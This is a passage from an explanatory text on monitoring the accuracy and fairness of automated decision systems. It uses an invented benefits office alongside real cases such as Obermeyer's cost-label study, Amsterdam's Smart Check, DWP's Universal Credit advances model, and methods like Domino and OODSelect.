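A surrogate label is a stand-in for a missing or expensive label. Dolin and colleagues list examples from health care: billing codes, laboratory results, and 30-day hospital readmission in place of 90-day readmission. They warn that surrogate labels can be noisy or get worse over time.

An organisation could also use a language model to produce the labels. At the benefits office, a model could read each claim's documents, or later notes and appeal letters, and classify the claimant as entitled or not. It could label all 10,000 claims overnight, using the same instructions for each. Dolin and colleagues limit their proposals to predictive models, so they offer no tested method for checking such labels.

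These labels can go wrong in several ways. The office's document reader also uses a language model, and a second model may make the same mistake of adding a reminder to an invoice, so both would report the same wrong income. If the labelling model reads the caseworker's notes, it may repeat the final decision, and the office would again be measuring the approval rate. An update to the labelling model can also look like a change in the software it checks.

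The office can use the random sample to correct for errors in the surrogate labels. Suppose that, by the language model's labels, the recommendations are right on 96.8% of all 10,000 claims. In the sample of 600 claims, 580 recommendations (96.7%) are right by the model's labels and 570 (95.0%) by the experts' labels. The model's labels therefore overstate accuracy by about 1.7 points, so the corrected estimate for the month is 95.1%. The more closely the two sets of labels agree claim by claim, the more precise this estimate is than one from the sample alone. A correction calculated for all claims may still be wrong for self-employed people, whose documents are the hardest to read.

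### Cost in place of illness

Even a label that is accurate, complete and easy to collect can measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case, commercial software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care programmes for people with complex needs. The software used each patient's predicted future health care costs as a measure of illness.

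The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The software did not use race as an input. It looked fair when judged by cost, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues then checked the scores against diagnoses and laboratory tests. At the score where patients were automatically put forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, largely because they got less care. Scores that predicted cost accurately therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were. In a simulation that removed the gap in illness between Black and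 White patients with the same score, the share of Black patients among those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Ordinary checks would probably have missed this. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that a conventional evaluation would have cleared cost as a reliable, well-measured quantity. Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much the choice of label mattered by training three new models in the same way on different labels: total cost, avoidable cost and the number of chronic conditions that flared up. All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, but Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the total-cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model. Predictive accuracy could not show which label to use, so someone had to decide what the programme was for.

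Human review did little to raise the share of Black patients enrolled. Doctors received information about patients with risk scores above the 55th percentile and considered whether to enrol them. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected who could enrol, so this is not clear evidence of automation bias.

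The programme itself might have improved the health of the patients the software selected, which would have made their scores look too high. The researchers ran several tests to rule out a large effect before using health to check the scores.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere. The same mechanism could appear wherever a convenient record depends on people's access to a service. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* calls this label bias and asks evaluators to check whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The benefits office would make the same mistake if it counted every refusal without an appeal as correct.

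### What proxies can show before labels arrive

An office waiting for labels can watch proxies, signals that may change when accuracy does. Solozobov sorts them into seven groups. The examples here apply his groups to the invented benefits office.

| Proxy | What it might pick up | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores | Many more low scores than last month | Errors that leave the spread of scores unchanged |
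| Distribution of inputs | More claimants with income from platform work | A change in the law |
| The model's uncertainty | More scores close to the threshold | Confident mistakes |
| Disagreement with a second model | Unusual claims that the two models score differently | Mistakes that both models make |
| Operational signals, such as overrides and complaints | More complaints after an upgrade | Whether the software, a new policy or a staff shortage is the cause |
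| Early outcomes | More quick successful appeals | A change in how fast people appeal |
| Approximate labels from other data | More mismatches with tax records | Errors in the other data |

Solozobov tested the first three groups on a public set of 590,540 online transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. He trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days and then altered the data in the next five periods. The proxies registered a change in all five periods when he added noise to three of the inputs, and again when he changed inputs and labels together. But when he left the inputs alone and relabelled a growing share of the fraud as legitimate, the proxies registered no change in any period.

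The proxies were certain to fail the third test because they used only the inputs and the model's outputs, which had not changed. The successes are less impressive than they sound, because the shift in the inputs was more than 50 times the alarm threshold for that measure. Solozobov also counted a detection when the monitoring score differed from the score for an undisturbed copy of the same period, and a running system has no such copy.

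In these tests, the proxies did not track the model's actual performance, which Solozobov measured with the F1 score. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of fraud the model flags with the share of its flags that are right. The proxies reacted in the first period with noisy inputs, although the noise did no harm (F1 was 0.179, against 0.178 without it). By the last period of the relabelling test, F1 had fallen to 0.008, against 0.142 in the undisturbed data, but the proxies showed no difference.

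The benefits office could run into the same problem. If a new law lets self-employed people deduct more expenses, the same invoices arrive and the model gives the same scores, but some of the refusals are now wrong. Software that estimates accuracy from the model's scores would miss this too, because it relies on the scores being well calibrated, and Solozobov notes that they tend not to be under this kind of concept drift.

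Overrides are a proxy that reviewed systems provide without extra work, and Solozobov suggests that more manual review can mean that staff are losing trust in the model. Fewer overrides don't necessarily mean better recommendations, though. At the benefits office, overrides fell from 450 to 300 because caseworkers caught fewer errors, so reading the drop as a sign of better recommendations would repeat the mistake of using caseworkers' decisions as labels.

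Solozobov concludes that organisations still need regular checks against true outcomes, and suggests at least one every 30 days. He presents this interval as a hypothesis, and it follows from a rate of decay that he chose for his model rather than measured. A monthly sample is a reasonable starting point for the benefits office, with an extra one after any change to the law, the guideline or a component.

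## Measuring performance for known groups

Once experts have labelled a sample of claims, the office can calculate an error rate for each cohort it has recorded as well as for all claims together. The overall rate is the average of the cohort rates, weighted by size:

overall error rate = *w*₁ × *e*₁ + *w*₂ × *e*₂ + …

Here *w* is a cohort's share of all cases and *e* is its error rate. Suppose for the moment that the invented benefits office knows the right answer for every claim. Its recommendations look like this:

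| | Claims each month | Wrong in month 1 | Error rate | Wrong in month 4 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 500 | 25 | 5% | 120 | 24% |
| All others | 9,500 | 475 | 5% | 380 | 4% |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 5.0% | 500 | 5.0% |

In month 4, the formula gives an overall error rate of 0.05 × 24% + 0.95 × 4% = 1.2% + 3.8% = 5.0%. Overall accuracy stays at 95.0%, while accuracy for self-employed people falls from 95% to 76%. The upgrade removed 95 errors from the other claims and added 95 to the self-employed ones. Because the other group is 19 times larger, a one-point gain in its accuracy cancels a 19-point loss for the self-employed. Even if the software got every self-employed claim wrong and every other claim right, the manager would still see 95% accuracy.

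Dolin and colleagues propose testing whether performance has fallen by more than a margin the organisation chooses in advance. With a two-point margin, the benefits office passes the test for all claims combined but fails it badly for self-employed claims, so it needs to run it for each cohort. It also needs the same table for final decisions, because caseworkers may correct most errors in one group and few in the other.

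Averages can also mislead an organisation that is choosing a model. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, describes MIT research in which a team trained thousands of models in one setting and tested them in another. Some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at a second hospital, although their average performance there was high. The team searched for patients on whom the ranking of the models reversed, so the 75% figure is not an estimate of how common such reversals usually are.

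### When the mix of cases changes

The two groups at the benefits office stayed the same size. If group sizes change, the overall average can move in the opposite direction from the average for every group, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. For example, a second invented office serves a seaside town where many self-employed people claim benefits in winter.

| | January claims | Error rate | July claims | Error rate |
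|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 2,000 | 20% | 500 | 24% |
| All others | 8,000 | 3% | 9,500 | 4% |
| Total | 10,000 | 6.4% | 10,000 | 5.0% |

Both groups do worse in July, yet the overall error rate falls because difficult claims make up a smaller share of the total. To remove the effect of this change in mix, the office can apply January's shares to July's error rates, which gives 0.2 × 24% + 0.8 × 4% = 8.0%. Worse performance therefore added 1.6 points to January's 6.4%, and the easier mix lowered it by 3.0 points.

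The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a milder version of this problem in its benefit payments, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). The share of Universal Credit spending that DWP overpaid fell from 9.7% to 8.5% in a year, but the rate for all benefits fell by only 0.1 points. Universal Credit has one of the highest overpayment rates, and its share of benefit spending rose from 22.3% to 25.7%, so it contributed about 2.2 points to the overall rate in both years (share multiplied by rate). This isn't a full reversal, because both rates fell. The rates are sample estimates and include overpayments from any cause. The auditors also publish the overall rate without the State Pension, which has almost no overpayments and is so large that it obscures trends in other benefits. Without it, the rate is 6.0% instead of 3.2%.

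### Choosing the groups

The law defines some groups, such as those by age, sex, ethnicity or disability. The office should choose the rest by asking how the system could fail. It should compare claims by type of document, upload method and language of the form, since any of these might affect how the document reader performs. It should also look at groups with few cases in the training data, and at people whom a mistake would harm most, such as those with no savings.

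Checking one attribute at a time can hide a failure that affects particular combinations of attributes. Suppose the software gets 2% of claims wrong for younger people who apply online and for older people who apply on paper, but 8% for younger people who apply on paper and for older people who apply online. If the four groups are the same size, then young, old, paper and online claims all have an error rate of 5%. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but partial cancellation could make a serious gap look small.

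The office cannot check every combination, though. Six attributes with four values each give 240 pairs of values, and at the usual 5% test level, about 12 of those would look like failures by chance. Combining all six attributes gives 4,096 groups, with two or three claims in each. The office could measure each attribute separately, add the pairs that someone has reason to suspect (such as self-employed people who send photographs), and write down this list before seeing the results.

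### Choosing which errors to compare

A single error rate doesn't show which people the errors affect. Suppose 350 of the 500 self-employed claimants in month 4 are entitled, and 105 of the 120 errors are wrong refusals. Then the software recommends "refuse" for 30% of the entitled claimants and "grant" for 15 of the 150 who aren't entitled (10%).

Comparing groups is harder because the measures can disagree even when they are calculated correctly. For example, suppose 700 of 1,000 claimants in one group are entitled and 400 of 1,000 in another, and the software makes each kind of error at the same rate in both groups.

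| | Group A (700 entitled) | Group B (400 entitled) |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled people who get "refuse" | 42 of 700 (6%) | 24 of 400 (6%) |
| Other people who get "grant" | 42 of 300 (14%) | 84 of 600 (14%) |
| "Refuse" recommendations that are wrong | 42 of 300 (14%) | 24 of 540 (4%) |
| "Grant" recommendations that are wrong | 42 of 700 (6%) | 84 of 460 (18%) |

A "refuse" is about three times as likely to be wrong in group A, even though someone comparing the first two rows would call the software fair.

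Equal calibration doesn't ensure equal error rates either. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom 700 in group A and 400 in group B are entitled. The model gives only two scores, 0.80 and 0.30, and in each group exactly 80% and 30% of the people with those scores are entitled. For these figures to hold, 800 people in group A and 200 in group B must have the higher score. With the threshold at 0.60, the software refuses 60 of the 700 entitled people in group A (9%) and 240 of the 400 in group B (60%).

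Unless the software is nearly perfect, groups with different shares of entitled people can't be equal on all these measures at once, so someone has to decide which measure matters most. For the benefits office, that would probably be the share of entitled people the software marks "refuse", because those people lose money they need. The office would also check calibration in each group if caseworkers see the scores.

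### How many labelled cases a group needs

To detect a rise in a cohort's error rate from its normal level *p*₀ to a higher level *p*₁, the office needs roughly this many labelled cases from the cohort:

*n* = (1.96 × √(*p*₀ × (1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁ × (1 − *p*₁)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The 1.96 is the critical value for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects a real rise of this size four times out of five. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the formula gives (1.96 × 0.218 + 0.84 × 0.300)² / 0.05², or about 185 cases. If the office samples all claims uniformly, one in twenty is from a self-employed person, so it has to label about 3,700 claims to get 185.

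| Error rate rises from 5% to | Labelled cases needed in the cohort | Uniform sample needed if the cohort is 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1,030 | 20,600 |
| 10% | 185 | 3,700 |
| 15% | 53 | 1,060 |

The sample in the first row can't be collected in any one month, because the whole office receives only 10,000 claims in that time. The second is possible, but two experts spending 20 minutes each on 3,700 claims would need nearly 2,500 hours in total.

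The formula assumes that the office already knows the normal error rate. If it also has to estimate the month 1 rate from a sample, it needs about 435 labelled self-employed claims from each month, which is nearly all of them.

Large failures are much easier to find. The office's monthly sample of 600 contains about 30 self-employed claims, and five or more errors among them would be statistically significant if the normal rate is 5%. At month 4's true error rate of 24%, the sample would contain that many errors about 88% of the time, so it would probably reveal the problem if anyone split it by type of income. At a true rate of 10%, the chance is only about 18%.

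### Sampling more from small groups

The office could get 185 self-employed claims while keeping its total sample at 600 if it used stratified sampling, which means dividing the claims into groups and drawing a separate random sample from each. It would draw 185 self-employed claims and 415 others.

The office then has to correct for the imbalance when it calculates the overall error rate. In month 4, the sample would contain about 44 errors among the self-employed claims and 17 among the rest. That is 61 errors in 600 claims, or 10%, which is twice the true rate. Weighting each group's rate by its share of all claims brings the estimate back to about 5%. The margin of error for the overall estimate grows only from about 1.7 points to 1.8, while the margin for self-employed people shrinks from about 15 points to 6. An analyst who reuses the sample for another purpose needs the same weights,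 so the office should store each claim's chance of selection with its label.

Every cohort's rate should be reported with a confidence interval. The Wilson interval works better than the usual textbook formula when errors are rare or samples are small. If 7 of 30 claims are wrong, the 95% interval runs from 12% to 41%, and if 44 of 185 are wrong, it runs from 18% to 30%. If an office finds no errors in 20 claims from people over 80, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%, whereas the textbook formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the error rate were known exactly.

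Some cohorts are too small for any sampling scheme. If the office compares 60 districts, the highest and lowest error rates will mostly belong to districts with a handful of labelled claims, because one error changes their rate so much. Partial pooling reduces this by pulling each group's estimate towards the overall rate, and it pulls harder when the group has few cases:

pooled estimate = (errors in the group + *k* × overall rate) / (cases in the group + *k*)

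The constant *k* depends on how much the groups' true error rates differ, which analysts estimate from all the groups together. When the rates differ widely, *k* is small and each group's estimate moves little toward the overall rate. With *k* at 40 and an overall rate of 5%, the estimated error rate for a district with 2 errors in 10 claims moves from 20% to 8%.

That is sensible for ranking districts, but it can mislead an office that is looking for failures. The estimated error rate for self-employed people, who had 7 errors in 30 claims, would drop from 23% to 13%, although their true rate is 24%. Pooling works best when there is no reason to expect the groups to differ much, and a high raw rate in a small group should prompt more labelling even when the pooled rate looks fine. The office could also combine several months of data for the smallest groups, as long as no component changed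 during that time.

### When the attribute is missing

For some attributes, the office has no data, or many claims are marked "not stated". If the error rate is much higher for the "not stated" claims than for the rest, the group error rates calculated from the other claims are probably too low.

Another option is to use a recorded detail as a stand-in, such as the language of the application form instead of recent migration. This tends to shrink the gap. Suppose 10% of claimants are recent migrants, and the system makes errors on 15% of their claims and 5% of everyone else's. If 60% of migrants and 5% of other people use a foreign-language form, the error rate would be 10.7% for foreign-language forms and 5.4% for the rest, so a true gap of 10 points would look like one of about 5. A stand-in can also create a gap, for instance if the document reader does badly on foreign-language forms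 regardless of who fills them in. Finding no difference is therefore weak evidence that none exists, and finding a large difference is a reason to collect better data.

Better data could come from a confidential survey of a random sample of claimants after their decisions. Even complete records may not identify the groups for which a system performs worst. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found this for chest X-rays and images of skin lesions.

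### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam tested a model called Smart Check (*Slimme Check*) that flagged welfare applications for investigation. The model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists 15 data points covering housing, assets, income and earlier benefits. One employee checked each flag, a second carried out any investigation, and a third made the final decision.

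In Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, journalists got the city to run tests on its own data and share the totals. For the original model, they calculated four measures, broken down by citizenship.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
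| Among applicants who needed no investigation, share flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Among flagged applicants, share wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. The rates imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in this data and 60% of the others counted as needing investigation, and this difference is why the measures disagree. The city chose the second measure because investigators can demand bank statements and visit people at home, and it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

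The city trained the model on past investigations, and it admitted that staff had applied the "needs investigation" label subjectively. More than half of the training cases carried that label, whereas the old manual process flagged about 7% of the people on benefits.

Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The city then reweighted the training data. Among the cases that needed investigation, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among the cases that didn't. When it retrained the model, the gap nearly vanished. According to the Algorithm Register entry, the model treated groups more equally than the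 existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

Lighthouse Reports found that the correction widened the gap between parents and non-parents. It also widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on the fourth measure. When groups differ in the share of people who need investigating, an imperfect model can't be equal on every measure, but a more accurate one can narrow several gaps at once. The journalists therefore go slightly too far in saying that such a trade-off is mathematically guaranteed.

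In the 2023 live pilot, the bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Nobody has established why. The applicants were new, and the checks now had consequences, so investigators may have judged cases differently from the experts in the earlier test. Chance could also have contributed, since a pilot of a few months produces few wrong flags for each group. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low, which would explain why the model flagged so many people but not why the bias reversed.

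The city and the journalists disagree on the overall result. The city's project page on openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased, with almost no improvement in the likelihood of finding applications that needed one. The model completely replaced the manual process during the pilot, so the city had no manually screened applications from the same months for comparison. If it had sent a random fifth of applications through the old process, it could have assessed both performance and bias with much more confidence.

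In November 2023, the responsible alderman stopped the project because the city couldn't be certain it would prevent unintended discrimination. The lesson for others correcting a model is to measure every cohort again on new live cases, including cohorts that had no problem before.

### The UK's Universal Credit advances model

DWP uses a model to estimate the risk of fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which new claimants can get before their first regular payment. An employee reviews each high-risk request and approves or declines it. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness analysis of requests from April 2024 to March 2025, compares how often the model refers each group's requests to an employee and how often those referrals are correct, meaning that the employee declined the request.

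DWP divides each group's rate by the largest group's rate. It calls ratios outside the range 0.80 to 1.25 notable, a convention known as the four-fifths rule. It tests statistical significance separately, because with very many cases even a trivial difference is significant.

| Group | Compared with | Referral, ratio | Correct referral, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
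| Aged 25 to 34 | 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No illness reported | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP considers the outcome good when the two ratios move in the same direction, since a group with more fraudulent requests should get more referrals. By that test, the model does badly on people aged 45 and over and on non-UK nationals. DWP decided to retrain the model and keep using it in the meantime. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* describes the same groups as over-referred.

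But the direction test is too lenient. Couples pass it because both their ratios are below 1, yet their referrals were correct only about a quarter as often as those of single claimants. That ratio is worse than the 0.58 for people aged 55 to 65, which DWP treats as a problem.

The age gap would look even larger on Amsterdam's chosen measure, the share of a whole group that the model wrongly flags. People aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to get a referral as people aged 35 to 44, and a larger share of their referrals were wrong, so they were more than 2.8 times as likely to get a wrong referral. For people whose requests an employee then approved, the median delay was only one day.

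DWP advises caution about the ratio of 49 for people aged 66 and over because they made up only 0.1% of the requests. They are an unusual group because they qualify only through a younger partner or a move from an older benefit. The small sample makes the size of the ratio uncertain, but DWP found the difference statistically significant, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The published tables leave out absolute referral rates, but the ratio can be used to work out a limit. Since the model can't refer more than 100% of the oldest group, it must have referred at most about 2% of requests from people aged 35 to 44.

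The analysis doesn't cover sex, ethnicity or disability. DWP compares people on a protected characteristic (one that the Equality Act covers) only when it has answers from at least 70% of a group, and too few claimants with high-risk requests answered the optional equality questions. DWP could test only age, which it takes from the date of birth, so it couldn't examine combinations of protected characteristics.

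DWP's labels are better than those of many systems because employees don't see the risk rating or learn that a referral came from the model, and low-risk requests are mixed in with the high-risk ones. Their decisions are still judgements, and a declined request isn't proof of fraud. DWP uses the low-risk requests to look for fraud that the model missed, but it doesn't publish a comparison of missed fraud between groups.

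DWP says that its mixed sample combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions" and that the model finds fraud 2.9 times as effectively as this sample. If half of the sample were high-risk requests and DWP applied no weights, the sample's fraud rate would be at least half the model's, so the ratio could not exceed 2. DWP must therefore have weighted the results or drawn the same fraction of each group, but it doesn't explain which in its analysis.

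The IMA, which monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK after Brexit, opened a case on the model after stakeholders and independent researchers raised concerns about discrimination against certain nationalities. It closed the case without further action after DWP showed it confidential information that nationality isn't a risk factor in the model (*DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). A model that leaves out nationality can still produce unequal results, because other inputs can be related to nationality. DWP's published ratio of 2.27 covers all non-UK nationals together, so it can't confirm or contradict the IMA's conclusion that EU citizens face no increased risk. Testing that conclusion would require a separate row for EU citizens, with enough referrals to give a usable interval.

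## Finding failing groups that nobody defined

Amsterdam and DWP could compare only the groups that their records identified. Someone has to find a hidden subgroup, such as the claims with badly lit photographs, before anyone can measure it.

### Hidden stratification in medical images

Researchers in medical imaging ran into this problem early, because image archives usually store a diagnosis but little else about what the image shows. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) called it hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour. A model can miss a rare, aggressive kind while its overall accuracy stays high, and testers who use the same coarse label won't notice.

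They tried three ways of finding such groups. In schema completion, experts list the subclasses in advance and label them in the test data. The researchers did this for a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.994. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The model found 98.1% of all 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (those in the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. It missed only about four subtle fractures, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

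In a second set of X-rays, which radiologists had marked "normal" or "abnormal", the model's AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images with metal implants and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The radiologists had originally marked only 60% of the joint disease cases as abnormal, so the model had learned from many wrong labels.

In error auditing, someone looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Many of the collapsed lungs it had missed, which can be fatal if untreated, were in patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients already receiving treatment.

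The third method is clustering, which sorts cases into groups with similar features. The researchers applied a simple version (k-means) to the model's internal features and picked out a pair of clusters with very different error rates. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so a person looking at the two would probably have spotted the difference. Clustering failed for the joint disease, which showed in 12% of the images in one cluster and 8% in the other, although 43% of all the abnormal images showed it.

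A longer version under the same title, by Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), adds tests on a standard set of everyday photographs with 20 broad categories, each containing five types of object. The model was trained only on the broad categories, and in some of them its accuracy on the worst type was more than 30 points below its accuracy on the whole category. When the researchers shuffled the type labels within each category, the variance between types fell by 66% on average, so chance alone could not explain the gaps. Removing three quarters of the dolphins from the training data lowered accuracy by 4 points for marine mammals as a whole and by 14 points for dolphins.

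*Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, lists hidden stratification among the main sources of error. It notes that these failures often appear only when someone breaks the results down, for instance by tumour type or scanner.

### Automated slice discovery with Domino

Labelling subclasses and auditing errors take a lot of experts' time, so researchers have tried to automate the search. They call it slice discovery, where a slice is a group of cases that share a characteristic. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, give a formal definition of a failing slice:

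average performance inside the slice < average performance outside it − ε

The user chooses the margin ε. In month 4, the benefits office's recommendations were right for 76% of self-employed people and 96% of everyone else. With ε at 10 points, the self-employed are a failing slice because their accuracy is 20 points lower.

Domino takes a set of labelled cases and the model's predictions for them, and works in three steps:

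1. **Embed.** A neural network turns each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar cases close together. Domino uses networks trained on pairs of inputs and texts, so a photograph of snow lies near the phrase "snow".
2. **Slice.** A mixture model treats the cases as coming from several groups, each with its own typical embeddings, mix of labels and mix of predictions. The fitting algorithm estimates how likely each case is to belong to each group, updates the groups' typical values, and repeats until the values settle.
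3. **Describe.** Domino averages the embeddings in a group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and looks for the phrase closest to the result. The subtraction removes what the whole class has in common, so a group of birds photographed against the sky should get a phrase about the sky rather than the word "bird".

In the second step, each group gets a weight for each case:

weight = size of group × fit of embedding × (share with this label × share with this prediction)^γ

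Suppose the software marks an entitled person "refuse", and the person's documents fit two equally large groups equally well. In group A, 90% of people are entitled and 80% get "refuse", while in group B the shares are 70% and 30%. With γ at 1, the weights are 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the claim belongs to group A with a probability of 77%. With γ at 2, the probability rises to 92%. The method concentrates errors by collecting entitled people marked "refuse" in group A. With γ at 0, it would group claims by their documents alone. With a very high γ, it would mostly sort them by type of error, and the claims in a group might have nothing else in common.

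Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 settings that they had built with a known failing slice. The settings used photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, and covered three kinds of weakness: a group that was rare in training, a misleading correlation (such as the one with chest drains), and a group with many wrong labels. Domino identified 36% of the slices, while earlier methods found no more than 23%. For photographs, it ranked the correct name for the slice first in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the kind of weakness, and among its top ten phrases in 49% to 57%.

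Domino therefore missed nearly two thirds of the known failures, so a search that finds nothing is poor evidence that a system has no failing group. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give people a false sense of security, and advise continuing to run standard tests on representative, accurately labelled data.

In their results, a crude baseline that sorted cases only by label and prediction beat Domino on misleading correlations. An office could do the same before buying any tool by reading its wrong refusals and wrong grants separately. Embeddings from an outside network worked better than the tested model's own internal features, but the gap was much smaller for misleading correlations. A model that relies on chest drains has to represent them internally, but it may never have learned the features that distinguish a rare group. This could also explain why the 2019 clustering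 found the drains but not the joint disease.

### Discovered groups and recorded attributes

Domino's mixture model needs a label for every case, which a running system rarely has. Bissoto and colleagues removed the labels from the mixture model, so it groups cases by their embeddings and the predictions of the model being tested. They still needed labels to calculate each group's accuracy. But the benefits office could use this version to sort all 10,000 claims into 15 groups, the number Bissoto and colleagues used. It could then label 40 random claims from each group, for a total of 600, the size of its usual monthly sample.

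They first tested the method on a flaw they had created. They added two marks to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, and put both more often on images of patients with the disease. They treated the lines as a recorded attribute and the tag as an unrecorded one. Comparing images with and without the lines missed the much larger gap that the tag caused, but the groups the method found captured it.

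They then looked for real failures in a model that detects enlarged hearts, using 22,281 chest X-rays. The method consistently found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most groups were around 90%. The 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex and other illnesses, did not reveal any group that bad. The groups it found also did not match patients' sex, age or ethnicity, so more demographic breakdowns would probably not have found them.

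The comparison may be biased toward the discovery method. For the recorded attributes, Bissoto and colleagues averaged each image's results over all the attributes. An image that belonged to one group with 60% accuracy and 19 groups with 90% would count as 88.5%, so the low-accuracy group would be hard to detect. They also averaged results for the discovered groups, but over repeated runs of one method, which are likely to produce similar groups.

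In the skin lesion data, the mixture model found a group of 738 lesions, 17 of them malignant, on which the classifier's accuracy was only 5%. The classifier must have been wrong on about 700 of them, nearly all benign lesions that it called malignant. These could be similar-looking lesions that trigger false alarms. However, the mixture model also groups cases by prediction, and the researchers set γ at 50 for this data. The group may therefore partly be a collection of "malignant" predictions, most of which are wrong wherever cancer is rare.

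### When better models do worse

Models that do better on data like their training data usually also do better on new data, a pattern that researchers call accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, tested whether the pattern holds for all of the new data. This is the MIT research that Jarvis describes, and its search method, OODSelect, works like this:

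1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data, and measure each one's accuracy on held-out cases from the same source.
2. Run every model on the new data and record which cases it gets right.
3. Search for a subset of the new cases, of a chosen size, on which the models' accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with their accuracy in step 1.
4. Recalculate the correlation with models that played no part in the search.

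A negative correlation means models that looked better at the start tend to do worse on those cases. The researchers counted a subset as reversed when the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

| Task | New cases | Largest reversed subset |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays with or without a finding | 71,433 | 55,000 (75%) |
| Toxic online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (50%) |
| Tumours on tissue slides, one hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (40%) |
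| Wildlife in camera-trap photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 across all the new images but −0.60 on the subset. Models with better overall results tended to do worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining or an enlarged central chest area.

In Jarvis's article, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, puts the result more strongly, saying the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". Those percentages are the sizes of the largest reversed subsets. A correlation of −0.3 explains only 9% of the variation between models, so the best average model need not be the worst on those cases.

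The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets and was near zero on the cases that most models got wrong, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. The reversal also held when the models in step 4 had different architectures from those in the search. But step 4 tests new models on the same cases, so it shows only that other models fail in the same way on these X-rays. Patients at another hospital might differ.

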